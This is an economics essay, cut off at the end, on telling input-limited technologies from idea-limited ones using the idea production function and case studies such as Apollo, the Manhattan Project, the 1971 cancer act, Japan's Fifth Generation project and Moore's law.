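# Input-Limited and Idea-Limited Technologies, and When a Funding Surge Speeds Progress

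## What it means to be limited by inputs or by ideas

Some fields advance about as fast as their funders can pay for equipment, data and engineers. Others lack an idea they need, and extra money does little until somebody finds it. The difference matters most when a field's budget is about to jump. Suppose governments and investors are going to quadruple their spending on a technology, and a forecaster has to judge how many years sooner, if any, the field will reach its goal. If a shortage of staff and machines was holding researchers back, they may reach the goal in a fraction of the time. If nobody knows how to reach it, the money may mostly pay for more researchers who are stuck on the same problem.

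An *input* is anything research uses that money can buy, such as computing, data, equipment, materials and trained people. An *idea* is a concept or method, such as a chip design, an algorithm or a way of confining a hot gas. A field is *input-limited* if buying more inputs would bring proportionate progress within the period considered. It is *idea-limited* if progress depends on a concept or method that nobody has found yet, so that buying more inputs would bring little progress within that period. A *funding surge* is a severalfold rise in a field's spending within a few years.

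### Why the line is blurred

Economists distinguish ideas from other goods by whether many people can use them at once. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a survey of growth theory, follows the economist Paul Romer in treating ideas as instructions or recipes, which a second factory can follow without taking anything from the first. But when one team books a computer for the night, nobody else can use it. Trained people are like computers in this way. A scientist may be valuable only for knowing other people's ideas, but can still work on just one project at a time, and funders can hire scientists.

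The distinction between input-limited and idea-limited technologies is not sharp, because finding new ideas also takes inputs. A funder can't buy an idea that nobody has, but can pay people to look for it, and those people will need laboratories, machines and many failed experiments. In a later essay, Jones attributes new ideas to "the hard work and serendipity of people" and expects more researchers to produce more ideas, much as more autoworkers produce more cars. William Petty, a writer on taxation, similarly argued in 1682 that one ingenious person is more likely to turn up among four million people than among four hundred.

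If that is right, enough money would eventually produce almost any idea, although nobody can say in advance how much. It is therefore more useful to ask how much sooner money brings a result than whether money can bring it at all. The working definition uses an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in progress that follows a one per cent rise in spending, over a stated period. An elasticity near one means that the field is input-limited over that period. An elasticity near zero means that extra money hardly helps, probably because an idea is missing, though a shortage of something money can't quickly buy more of would have the same effect. Many fields fall in between, and no particular number separates the two kinds.

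### The idea production function

Growth economists have an equation for the link between research and new ideas, which they call the *idea production function*. Jones introduced the usual form in 1995 to describe whole economies, and other researchers have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips and crops:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas already found. In practice, analysts substitute a measure of performance, such as crop yield or the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which the stock grows. S is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the general pace of the field. The argument depends mostly on the two exponents.

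λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort, at a given moment and for a given stock of ideas. When λ is one, twice the effort yields twice the ideas. When it is below one, some of the added work is wasted, typically because teams duplicate one another, and economists call this "stepping on toes".

φ (phi) captures the effect of past discoveries on present research. Jones describes two opposite forces. Earlier ideas can give today's researchers better tools and a higher place to start from, which pushes φ up. Or the field can resemble a pond with a hundred fish in it, where each catch makes the next one harder, and that pushes φ down. The exponent is the net result of the two.

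*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting the equation to data, solves it by moving every A to one side and adding up research effort over time on the other. If effort is steady, the time needed to reach a given level of A is a fixed amount of work, which depends on φ and δ, divided by S^λ. Raising S changes only the divisor, so a forecaster with a fixed goal needs only λ to work out what fraction of the wait a given surge would remove.

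Take a goal that is twenty years off at the present level of effort, and let effort step up once and stay there.

| λ | Years to the goal if effort doubles | Years to the goal if effort quadruples | Rise in effort needed to halve the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 2.5 times |
| 0.2 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 32 times |

Doubling effort doubles the pace of discovery when λ is 1, but multiplies it by 1.68 when λ is 0.75 and by only 1.15 when λ is 0.2. When λ is 0.2, even quadrupling effort brings a twenty-year goal forward by less than five years.

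S is research effort, but a funder controls spending. Doubling spending may not double real research, as Erdil and colleagues point out, because a field that is already large bids up the price of what it buys. If a quadrupled budget raises wages and equipment prices by 60 per cent, effort rises only 2.5 times. If λ is 0.75, the pace of discovery then only doubles, and its elasticity with respect to spending is about 0.5.

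### What value λ takes

The published values are far apart. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some sign that journals had favoured certain results. The average was higher in studies that measured research by labour. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a set of case studies of American research, assumed a value of one and used 0.75 as a robustness check.

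Part of the gap arises because the groups measure effort differently. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending, including spending on equipment, by the wage of college graduates to get a number of "effective" researchers. A less able recruit earns less and so counts for less, which means S already reflects some of the waste that would appear as a low λ in another study. Erdil and colleagues doubt that this correction is complete, since the last researcher hired may still be less productive than the average one. Many of the pooled estimates compare whole countries, and a country's output of knowledge is only a rough guide to what would happen in a single field such as battery research.

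Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. If a country tried to double its research within a year, teams would duplicate each other's work and talent would become scarce, whereas a gradual expansion gives people time to train and spread out over different problems. Their data cover decades of gradual growth, so their benchmark of one looks too high for a surge, and I would treat even 0.75 as optimistic for the first few years.

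The data rarely settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues argue that researchers should rely on a measure of research input only if it predicts progress better than an equation in which λ is zero and effort has no effect. Often no available measure does. This doesn't prove that research effort is useless, because histories are short and noisy, and it is hard to know whose work to count.

### What φ adds

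φ comes back in when the forecaster fixes a date instead of a goal and asks how far the field will have got. It also governs whether research productivity, the growth rate that each effective researcher produces, falls as a technology improves, which happens whenever φ is below one.

In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, a survey of published estimates, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found an average φ just below one. The case studies by Bloom and colleagues imply a φ of about 0.8 for transistor density and about −2.4 for the American economy. This difference affects how much a funding surge achieves. If λ is one and steady effort would double A by some date, a funder who doubles effort from the start would raise A to 3.7 times its starting level by that date with φ at 0.8, but only to 2.4 times with φ at −2.4.

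*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes, in a model of AI research, that a level of technology has no natural units. The value of φ depends on the units chosen, so an analyst who measures the same history by the square of transistor density will get a different φ. A difference in φ between chip research and the rest of the economy therefore doesn't show that ideas are easier to find in chip research. λ doesn't change with these units, which is one more reason to give it priority when studying a funding surge.

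φ also may not be constant, so a value that fits the last thirty years may not fit the next ten. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for cancer, the years of life saved per research publication rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, so the work seems to have become easier before it became harder. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, call the shape of the idea production function a source of "fundamental uncertainty" about future growth.

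### What the equation leaves out

The equation adds all research up into a single quantity, S, which can hide the fact that an idea is missing. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and his objection applies well beyond AI. Petty argued that a bigger crowd is more likely to contain the rare person, but the equation depends on the much stronger assumption that enough ordinary work adds up to what the rare person does. That assumption may be harmless in a field where researchers know what to do next, but where they don't, it amounts to assuming that money will work.

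The equation also describes smooth progress, but discovery often comes in jumps. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers have updated constantly since 2013. They track how much less computing the program needs to reach a given playing strength. The gains were gradual, with small fluctuations, until 2020, when the developers added neural networks and the measure jumped. To fit such a history, Erdil and colleagues add random jumps to the equation. Whether Stockfish was input-limited in 2019 depends on the goal. It plausibly was for another year of ordinary gains, since the usual tweaking and testing was still producing improvements, but a gain as large as the one in 2020 required a different method.

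### The same field can be both

Most goals need several things to work together, and some of these may be input-limited while others are idea-limited. Suppose a technology has two unsolved problems that separate teams work on at the same time. The first requires building and testing, which will take ten years at present spending and speeds up in proportion to money. The second needs a new concept, which will arrive in eight years whatever anyone spends. The field is therefore ten years from its goal. A 25 per cent rise in the budget cuts the first problem to eight years and brings the goal two years closer. Quadrupling the budget cuts the first problem to two and a half years, but the goal is still eight years away. The field is input-limited for budget increases of up to 25 per cent and idea-limited beyond that, so most of the money added by quadrupling the budget does not bring the goal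 any closer.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draw the same lesson for whole economies, whose growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Tadepalli builds the point into his model by making research tasks poor substitutes for one another, so the slower of two kinds of improvement sets the pace. Diagnosing a field as a whole can therefore mislead. The diagnosis has to start from the sub-problem that will be solved last, and a funding surge can change which one that is.

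The period considered matters just as much. Suppose that a field lacks one idea, that its researchers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it in any year, and that quadrupling the budget raises the chance to 4 per cent. Over three years, the extra money raises the odds of success from about 6 per cent to about 12 per cent, so a breakthrough remains unlikely. Over thirty years, it raises them from 45 per cent to 71 per cent, which makes a breakthrough likely. A government planning for the next generation could therefore reasonably deny that the field is idea-limited, even if an investor with a five-year fund could reasonably say that it is.

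### Five checks

λ is so hard to estimate that forecasters are better off combining several kinds of evidence. The five checks below apply to any technology, including self-driving cars, fusion power and frontier AI.

1. Find out whether anyone knows a route to the goal, and which steps on it still lack a method.
2. Measure how progress in the field has responded to past increases in research effort.
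3. Work out what the new money would actually buy, after higher prices, shortages and delays.
4. Read the curves that relate the technology's performance to its inputs, or its cost to the amount produced, and see whether they lead to the goal.
5. Judge whether brute-force search, which means trying very many candidates and testing each one, could replace the missing idea.

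## Checking whether a known route to the goal exists

The forecaster writes down the goal, lists the problems that must be solved to reach it from today's technology, and finds out how many have known solutions. This takes some reading and a few conversations with engineers, but no statistics. It guards against the most serious mistake, which is expecting funding to supply a method that nobody has.

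An outsider must be able to tell whether the field has reached the goal. "Land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back" meets this test, but people could argue forever about whether anyone had managed to "conquer cancer". The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* treats clarity of purpose as a main difference between the three efforts in its title. The bomb and Moon programmes each had one aim, while energy research officials have pursued diverse supplies, commercial viability and environmental protection together, although these aims sometimes conflict. If the official goal is vague, the forecaster should choose a measurable substitute, such as a given death rate by a given year.

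The list of sub-problems is complete when engineers in the field agree that solving them all would achieve the goal. The forecaster then asks three questions about each one.

1. Does accepted theory allow a solution?
2. Has anyone shown one at small scale?
3. Can anyone write a costed plan for the full-scale version, with the steps as well as the price?

If the answer is yes every time, the sub-problem is probably input-limited. If theory allows a solution but nobody has demonstrated one, the sub-problem could be either input-limited or idea-limited. If nobody can describe an approach whose cost is worth estimating, it is idea-limited, and one essential sub-problem of that kind holds up the whole field.

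The table applies the questions to five programmes, as things stood when their funders committed themselves.

| Sub-problem | Does theory allow it? | Shown at small scale? | Costed plan? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942: separate bomb-grade uranium | Yes | Yes, in microscopic amounts | Yes, far too low | Solved by 1945 |
| Manhattan Project, 1942: make plutonium in a reactor | Yes | Yes, a first chain reaction and traces of plutonium | Yes, far too low | Solved by 1945 |
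| Apollo, 1961: build a big enough rocket | Yes | Yes, smaller rockets | Yes | Solved by 1968 |
| Apollo, 1961: keep a crew healthy while weightless | No known obstacle | Under two hours for people, days for animals | Yes, with a fallback | Solved, fallback not needed |
| National Cancer Act, 1971: cure the common cancers | Unclear what to attack | Only in a few rarer cancers | No | Still unsolved for most advanced cases |
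| Fifth Generation, 1982: build fast parallel logic machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Solved |
| Fifth Generation, 1982: make computers understand ordinary language | No theory of how | Only on narrow subjects | Budget but no method | Not solved by the project |
| Strategic Computing, 1983: make a vehicle that sees and drives across country | No theory of how | Only slowly, in simple scenes | Budget but no method | Not solved by the programme |

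### Manhattan and Apollo

The result of this check depends heavily on when it is made. For the atomic bomb, it would have come out badly in 1939, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. The American government's small exploratory committee got little done over the next couple of years. By December 1942, when President Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb, the check would have come out fairly well, because British physicists had calculated that one was feasible and a team in Chicago had just run the first controlled chain reaction.

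Most of the money then went into factories. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, puts the plants that made the nuclear material at about 80 per cent of the total and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, at 4 per cent. The Congressional Research Service gives an original estimate of $148 million, for 1942 to 1944, and a final cost of $2.2 billion by 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. A costed plan can evidently be very wrong about the price and still be a sign of a known route, as long as the extra money buys more of the things on the list.

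Apollo's planners had time to be more careful. In May 1959, NASA's engineers could not agree whether to aim for a Moon landing or just a flight around the Moon, according to the agency's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959). Less than two years later, a NASA working group under George Low, who ran the human spaceflight programme, concluded that a safe flight needed "no invention or breakthrough".

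Low's group still had plenty to find out. Nobody had yet been weightless for more than a minute, and Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight two months later lasted less than two hours. The engineers didn't know how much radiation shielding a crew would need, what the lunar surface was like, or exactly how hot a spacecraft would get when it hit the atmosphere at one and a half times the speed of a returning satellite. But these were gaps in measurement, and the group could name the satellites, probes and test flights that would fill them, mostly within three to five years. A field without a method couldn't draw up such a schedule. If crews turned out not to tolerate weightlessness, the engineers could build artificial gravity into the spacecraft and accept the extra weight.

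Low's group described two ways to reach the Moon. One was to refuel in Earth orbit, with six or seven launches per trip, and the other was to use one enormous rocket. NASA eventually chose a third method, sending a small separate lander down from lunar orbit, which made a single Saturn V enough for the trip. Most of the list still applied after this change. The group forecast a landing between 1968 and 1971, and the first came in July 1969.

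Estimated costs varied far more than estimated dates. Low's group expected about $7 billion over ten years. According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a history of the programme, a White House committee had put the landing at $26 billion to $38 billion on top of $8 billion for the earlier stages, and NASA's deputy head told President Kennedy that catching up with the Soviet Union might cost $40 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses budget documents to put the spending at $25.8 billion, while NASA's own total was $19.4 billion.

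Funding still seems to determine how quickly lunar travel progresses. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) puts Apollo's spending up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis, NASA's present Moon programme, will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's commitment, and Artemis will have taken eleven if it keeps to its schedule. This is how an input-limited field would behave, but it is only loose support because the two programmes differ in aims and inherited technology.

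### Two computing programmes that scheduled their breakthroughs

A project can have a clear, measurable goal without a known route to it. Japan's trade ministry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, and spent more than 50 billion yen on it, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Early plans included a translation system with about 90 per cent accuracy. The engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but they didn't find a way to give a machine the everyday knowledge people use to understand a sentence.

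DARPA, the American military's research agency, began Strategic Computing a year later and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. It wanted a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Its planners set yearly milestones for the vehicle and estimated how many if-then rules its navigation software would need and how fast a computer would have to run them. But nobody knew whether such rules could guide a vehicle across open country, so the planners had in effect treated a missing method as a hardware requirement. The vehicle followed a test road at about 20 kilometres an hour, and DARPA cut back the work in the late 1980s.

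A costed plan should count as evidence of a known route only if it explains how each step will work, because people can set a date and a budget for a step like "understand language" without knowing how to do it.

These budgets were tiny compared with Apollo's, so nobody knows what an Apollo-sized effort would have achieved. Later successes with language and driving also used far more computing than anyone could have bought in the 1980s. The programmes may therefore have lacked an input as well as ideas. Either way, doubling their budgets would probably have made little difference by 1993.

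### Why some problems yield to money

When President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to fight cancer, he called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", according to *National Cancer Act of 1971*, a short history of the law. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled, from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* recalls that Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer research institute, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws.

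In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. He thought that the usual answers, political will and money, mattered, but that for some problems nobody knew what to do. He spent much of the next three decades trying to explain why.

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, concedes that some fields, such as the treatment of certain tropical diseases, are backward because nobody funded them. But lack of funding can't explain why doctors had learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer, for which a cure would have been very profitable. His first answer is that fields advance quickly when they can draw on a strong applied science, which helps inventors avoid dead ends and lets them test a design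 in a wind tunnel or pilot plant before building it at full scale.

According to Nelson, some fields have a strong science because their technologies lend themselves to clean experiments. Researchers can specify exactly what they did, shield the experiment from outside influences, get a clear result quickly, and expect somebody elsewhere to repeat it, so understanding and practice improve each other.

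Nelson contrasts medicine with education. People discovered that limes prevent scurvy long before they knew about vitamins, and the discovery was useful at once because a lime is much the same on every ship. A teaching method's results depend on the teacher, the other children and what happens at home. Schools that try to copy a successful experiment often can't tell which part of it mattered, and may need years to find out whether the copy worked. Nelson insists that these difficulties have nothing to do with the quality of education researchers.

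He concludes that spending heavily on better practice is "a poor bet" where understanding is weak, and that funders should pay for the science first and expect a long wait. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, still lists schooling as a field with little progress, and adds global warming as a problem whose needed technology has been hard to develop.

His later work complicates the advice. In *How Medical Know-how Progresses*, Nelson (2007) points out that cataract surgery improved enormously through new devices, with hardly any new knowledge of the eye. By contrast, scientists knew which genetic defect caused cystic fibrosis but had no cure. Drugs that correct the faulty protein arrived from 2012 onwards, more than twenty years after researchers had identified the gene. If progress can be fast without understanding and slow despite it, the ability to test things looks like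 a more useful sign than understanding.

For a sub-problem without a method, the value of extra funding also depends on how soon and how clearly a team can tell whether an attempt worked. If feedback is quick and clear, a funder can pay for many parallel attempts and hope that one succeeds. More attempts won't help much if feedback takes ten years and people dispute it.

In 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, turned these ideas into three rules, which ASU News summarises in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. A technology is a good candidate for research money if it embodies the link between cause and cure, as a vaccine does, if people can judge its effects by uncontroversial criteria, and if the research improves an existing standard technical core. Where these conditions aren't met, Sarewitz and Nelson say funders should describe the work as long-term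 exploration with a significant chance of failure.

Meeting the rules makes progress more likely, but Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Their counterexample is Alessandro Volta's battery, which he invented without a body of theory to draw on or an earlier device to improve. They would use the rules mainly to screen out unpromising routes.

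### What the cancer money bought later

The cancer programme fits Nelson's warning if judged after five years, but it looks much better after thirty. The Act paid for 15 new research centres, according to the National Cancer Institute, and for an expansion of the institute's search for viruses that cause cancer. Most human cancers turned out not to come from viruses, but studying the viruses led biologists to oncogenes, genes that can turn a healthy cell cancerous and that mostly start out as ordinary genes in the body. Frank Rauscher, who ran the institute from 1972 to 1976, suggested in a statement for the Cancer History Project that this may be among the programme's most important legacies.

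Such knowledge let researchers design drugs against particular cancers. Gleevec, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the protein made by the abnormal gene that drives one kind of leukaemia. But Nelson still called it an exception in 2007, when researchers found most new cancer drugs by something close to trial and error. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and then fell by about a third over the next three decades, though a large part of the decline came from less smoking and earlier detection.

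It is hard to know how much the surge contributed. The virus programme began in the 1960s, biologists might have found oncogenes without the extra money, and Rauscher was assessing his own institute. Still, the episode makes it plausible that early money can build a base for later ideas. It also blurs Nelson's distinction between paying for practice and paying for science, since the virus researchers hoped for vaccines but produced basic biology. A forecaster can therefore allow for some return on money spent before a route exists, but should expect it decades later and in a form the funders did not plan.

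### Three common errors

Hindsight makes successes look as if they had always had a route, so evidence from before the result is more reliable than evidence from after it. In The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, Andrew von Eschenbach, a former head of the National Cancer Institute, says that at the beginning "we didn't understand cancer". He is probably right, but he was looking back over fifty years. Spiegelman's remark and the Low report of 1961 are better evidence because they date from when the outcome was unknown. Benno Schmidt, who championed the cancer campaign, recalls in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* that critics at the time also said the fundamental knowledge was missing, though he thought they were mistaken.

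It is easy to make the same error about failures. Many informed Americans took the Fifth Generation project seriously in 1982, and Strategic Computing was partly a response to it. An honest forecaster at the time would have given the Fifth Generation project some chance of success.

Another error is to treat an existence proof as a route. Birds showed that heavy things could fly, but people who built flapping wings failed. Aircraft became practical after George Cayley separated lift from thrust and the Wright brothers worked out how to steer. Brains show that matter can think, but not that today's AI methods will lead to general intelligence. The Sun shows that fusion works, but it holds its fuel together with gravity that no reactor can copy. A brilliant teacher is an existence proof too, but as Nelson points out about schools, nobody can reliably say what to copy. An existence proof is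 useful because it shows that the goal is possible, but it helps only with the question about theory. An advocate is making this error when they keep returning to the example but can't say which feature of it engineers should reproduce or what the first step would cost.

Even the Manhattan Project, the best-known example of an input-limited programme, needed some invention to solve sub-problems that nobody had listed. In 1944 the first big plutonium reactor shut itself down soon after it started, because xenon, a by-product, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Luckily, the engineers had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and they got the reactor running by filling them. In the same year, scientists at Los Alamos learned that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the bomb they had designed. They had to switch to a much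 harder design, until then a side project, which used explosives to crush the plutonium inwards.

Suppose a project has six essential sub-problems, each with a 90 per cent chance of being solved within ten years. If the chances are independent, the project has a 53 per cent chance of solving all six. If there are also two essential sub-problems that nobody listed, each with a 50 per cent chance of being solved in that time, the chance of solving all eight is only 13 per cent.

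The missing item need not be technical. Engineers had long known how to make liquid fuel from coal when the United States set up its Synthetic Fuels Corporation after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The corporation closed in 1986, when oil had become cheap again and the projects had run into environmental and political trouble. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had a single customer, the government, so they never had to compete on price. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* cites researchers who make this point and consider both programmes poor models for energy policy.

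If a team completes the items on its list of sub-problems and the finish date still moves back, this suggests the list is incomplete. Forecasters can check for this by comparing dated versions of the list. If engineers add problems as fast as they solve them, the costed plan covers only part of the route, and a larger budget may only bring them to the unknown part sooner.

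## Measuring how progress has responded to past research effort

Even when engineers know how to reach a goal, a forecaster still has to judge how much faster they would get there with more money. The best evidence is usually what happened when the field's budget grew in the past. Bloom and colleagues developed the standard method for analyzing this evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (*American Economic Review*, 2020). They compare how much research a technology needed at different dates to keep improving at the same percentage rate. In nearly every case, it needed far more research at later dates.

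### The calculation

The analyst starts with a measure of performance, such as the yield of a crop, and works out how fast it grew each year. The analyst then counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by a skilled wage. Bloom and colleagues use the earnings of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as that wage. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers.

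Wages are a better deflator than consumer prices because, in a growing economy, the same staff costs more each year even after inflation. An analyst who corrected only for inflation would mistake those pay rises for extra research. Clancy (2023) gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, written for the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its spending has quadrupled, but dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on equipment, the industry employs 500 scientists in each year, and the other 500 effective researchers represent spending on equipment.

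### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 per cent with annual compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers from around the world and dividing it by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold over the period.

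If effort in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity fell from 35 in that year to just under 2 (35 divided by 18) in 2014. It fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. Density doubled about 21 times over the period, and each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Weighting each company's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives a fall of only 8-fold. A broader definition, which counts all research spending by specialist chip companies, gives a 26-fold fall. The fall is 347-fold for Intel alone and 352-fold for Intel and AMD together.

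Intel is a poor guide to the industry over this period. In 1971 it was three years old and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so its spending was bound to grow greatly. A post on the blog Nintil raises the possibility, based on the Intel figure, that some companies got worse at research. This is possible, but the industry-wide definitions all give a fall of at least 8-fold.

The choice of wage matters less. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, in which case average pay would understate wage growth for equally able graduates. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) allows for this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth, which reduces the fall in research productivity for chips from 6.8 to 5.8 per cent a year.

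### Crops, drugs, companies and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for a range of other cases, and the table gives their main estimates.

| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 |
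| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 at the faster rate |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| American listed companies, average | Three decades | about −10% | 7 |
| Productivity of the American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 |

Each crop has a range because Bloom and colleagues used two definitions of research. The narrower one counts only work on better plants, and the wider one adds work on protecting them from pests and disease. Cotton, under the wider definition, is the only exception to the general decline.

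For drugs, the output is the number of new compounds that American regulators approved each year. Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then picked up, leaving an overall fall by a factor of 5. Approval counts don't measure how much each drug helps patients, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, measuring effort by scientific papers and clinical trials. Research productivity has mostly declined there too.

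Research productivity, measured using sales, employment and stock market value, fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies. This evidence is weaker because a company's sales can rise when it enters a new market, even if its technology has not improved.

For the economy as a whole, the output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because growth in total factor productivity slowed by less than half. Clancy reports similar results for companies in China and Germany, and for a wider set of countries and industries between 1996 and 2015, with some exceptions.

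### Why falling research productivity is not a diagnosis

Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips for more than four decades, while their research effort rose 18-fold. The field responded to money even though its growth rate stayed the same, because ideas became more expensive and the industry kept up the pace by spending more, as one would expect in an input-limited field. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on the Progress Forum, notes that if rising difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them.

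How fast research productivity falls also depends on how fast a field expands. It fell faster each year for chips than for the American economy, even though each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next doubling by only 14 per cent, while each doubling of the economy's productivity raised it about six- to ninefold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in chips because effort grew so quickly, and researchers used up the easier ideas sooner. A funding surge should likewise make research productivity drop sharply, even if the surge succeeds.

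The chip record is not enough to determine how strongly progress responds to effort. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to effort, is one, and they attribute the whole fall in research productivity to φ, the effect of past discoveries. But if effort grew smoothly at 6.7 per cent a year and chip density at 35 per cent, other pairs of values for λ and φ fit the history exactly as well. These pairs imply very different outcomes if the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level.

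| λ | φ that fits the record | Years to reach 2014's chip density at 1971's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 253 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 154 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 43 |

If λ is one, the industry did about 253 years' worth of research, at the 1971 rate, in 43 years, and without the extra effort the chips of 2014 would have taken about two centuries longer to arrive. If λ is zero, the extra effort made no difference. The two curves alone can't rule this out, but nobody who knows the industry believes it, because of what engineers know about how they shrank transistors.

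The industry also treated Moore's law as a target. If companies hired as many researchers as they needed to stay on schedule, the schedule partly caused the rise in research effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make estimates of the idea production function highly unreliable.

To learn how a field responds to research effort, a forecaster needs a period when effort changed abruptly for some outside reason, such as a change of government. Suppose a technology has been improving by 10 per cent a year and politicians then double its research budget. If it improves by 14 per cent a year once the new projects have had time to produce results, progress is 1.4 times as fast and the elasticity is about 0.5. If it still improves by 10 per cent a year long after that point, the field may lack an idea, or the extra money may have gone into higher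 wages.

The forecaster has to allow for a delay between research and results. Bloom and colleagues assume a five-year lag in one of their semiconductor calculations. Data on several such episodes, or on a similar field whose budget did not change, also helps, because one acceleration could be a coincidence.

### Is exponential growth the right yardstick?

The best-known objection concerns the word "harder". In the blog post *Must-Read*, the Berkeley economist DeLong (2017) points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 25-fold. DeLong did not find it surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. On these numbers, each later researcher added more than a million times as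 many transistors as each early one. Eight months later, in *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

Clancy uses corn to show that whether research seems to be getting less productive depends on how progress is measured. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Because yields were rising, that steady gain meant percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year, which Bloom and colleagues would take as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find.

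Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, because in many models of economic growth a steady flow of such ideas makes incomes grow at a steady rate. They call the definition a convenience and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

DeLong is right that the chip figures don't show a decline in what researchers accomplish. But his objection doesn't apply to drugs, because Bloom and colleagues count approvals rather than percentage growth in approvals, and approvals per researcher still fell. The objection also makes little difference to a forecaster with a fixed target. If the goal is to double chip density again, and the last few doublings each took 14 per cent more effort than the one before, the budget is the same whether or not the trend is called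 a decline in productivity. The choice of measure causes an error only if the forecaster measures past progress in percentages and the remaining distance in absolute units.

### Other fields and other causes

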